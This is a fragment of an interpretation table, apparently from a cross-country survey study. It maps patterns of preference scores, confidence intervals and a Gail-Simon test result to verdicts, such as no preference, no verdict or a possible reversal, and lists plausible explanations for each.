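| Within 10 points of zero, with high shares for both stories | No overall preference that matters | People see both changes as growth, they say yes to any such story, or opposing groups cancel out |
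| Within 10 points of zero, with low shares for both stories | No overall preference that matters | People see a shift in focus, they reject both changes, or the stories are unclear |
| An interval that includes zero and extends beyond 10 points | No verdict | Agreement, indifference and, if the interval also extends below −10, a reversal that matters |
| A positive average with one negative country and a non-significant Gail-Simon test | The average is positive, but a reversal is possible | The negative score is chance, or the study is too small to confirm a real reversal |
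| Most edges agree but the winners differ | Many upgrades are shared, but the recommended value is not | One influential edge differs, an edge is missing for lack of data, or a local value ranks above the shared ones |
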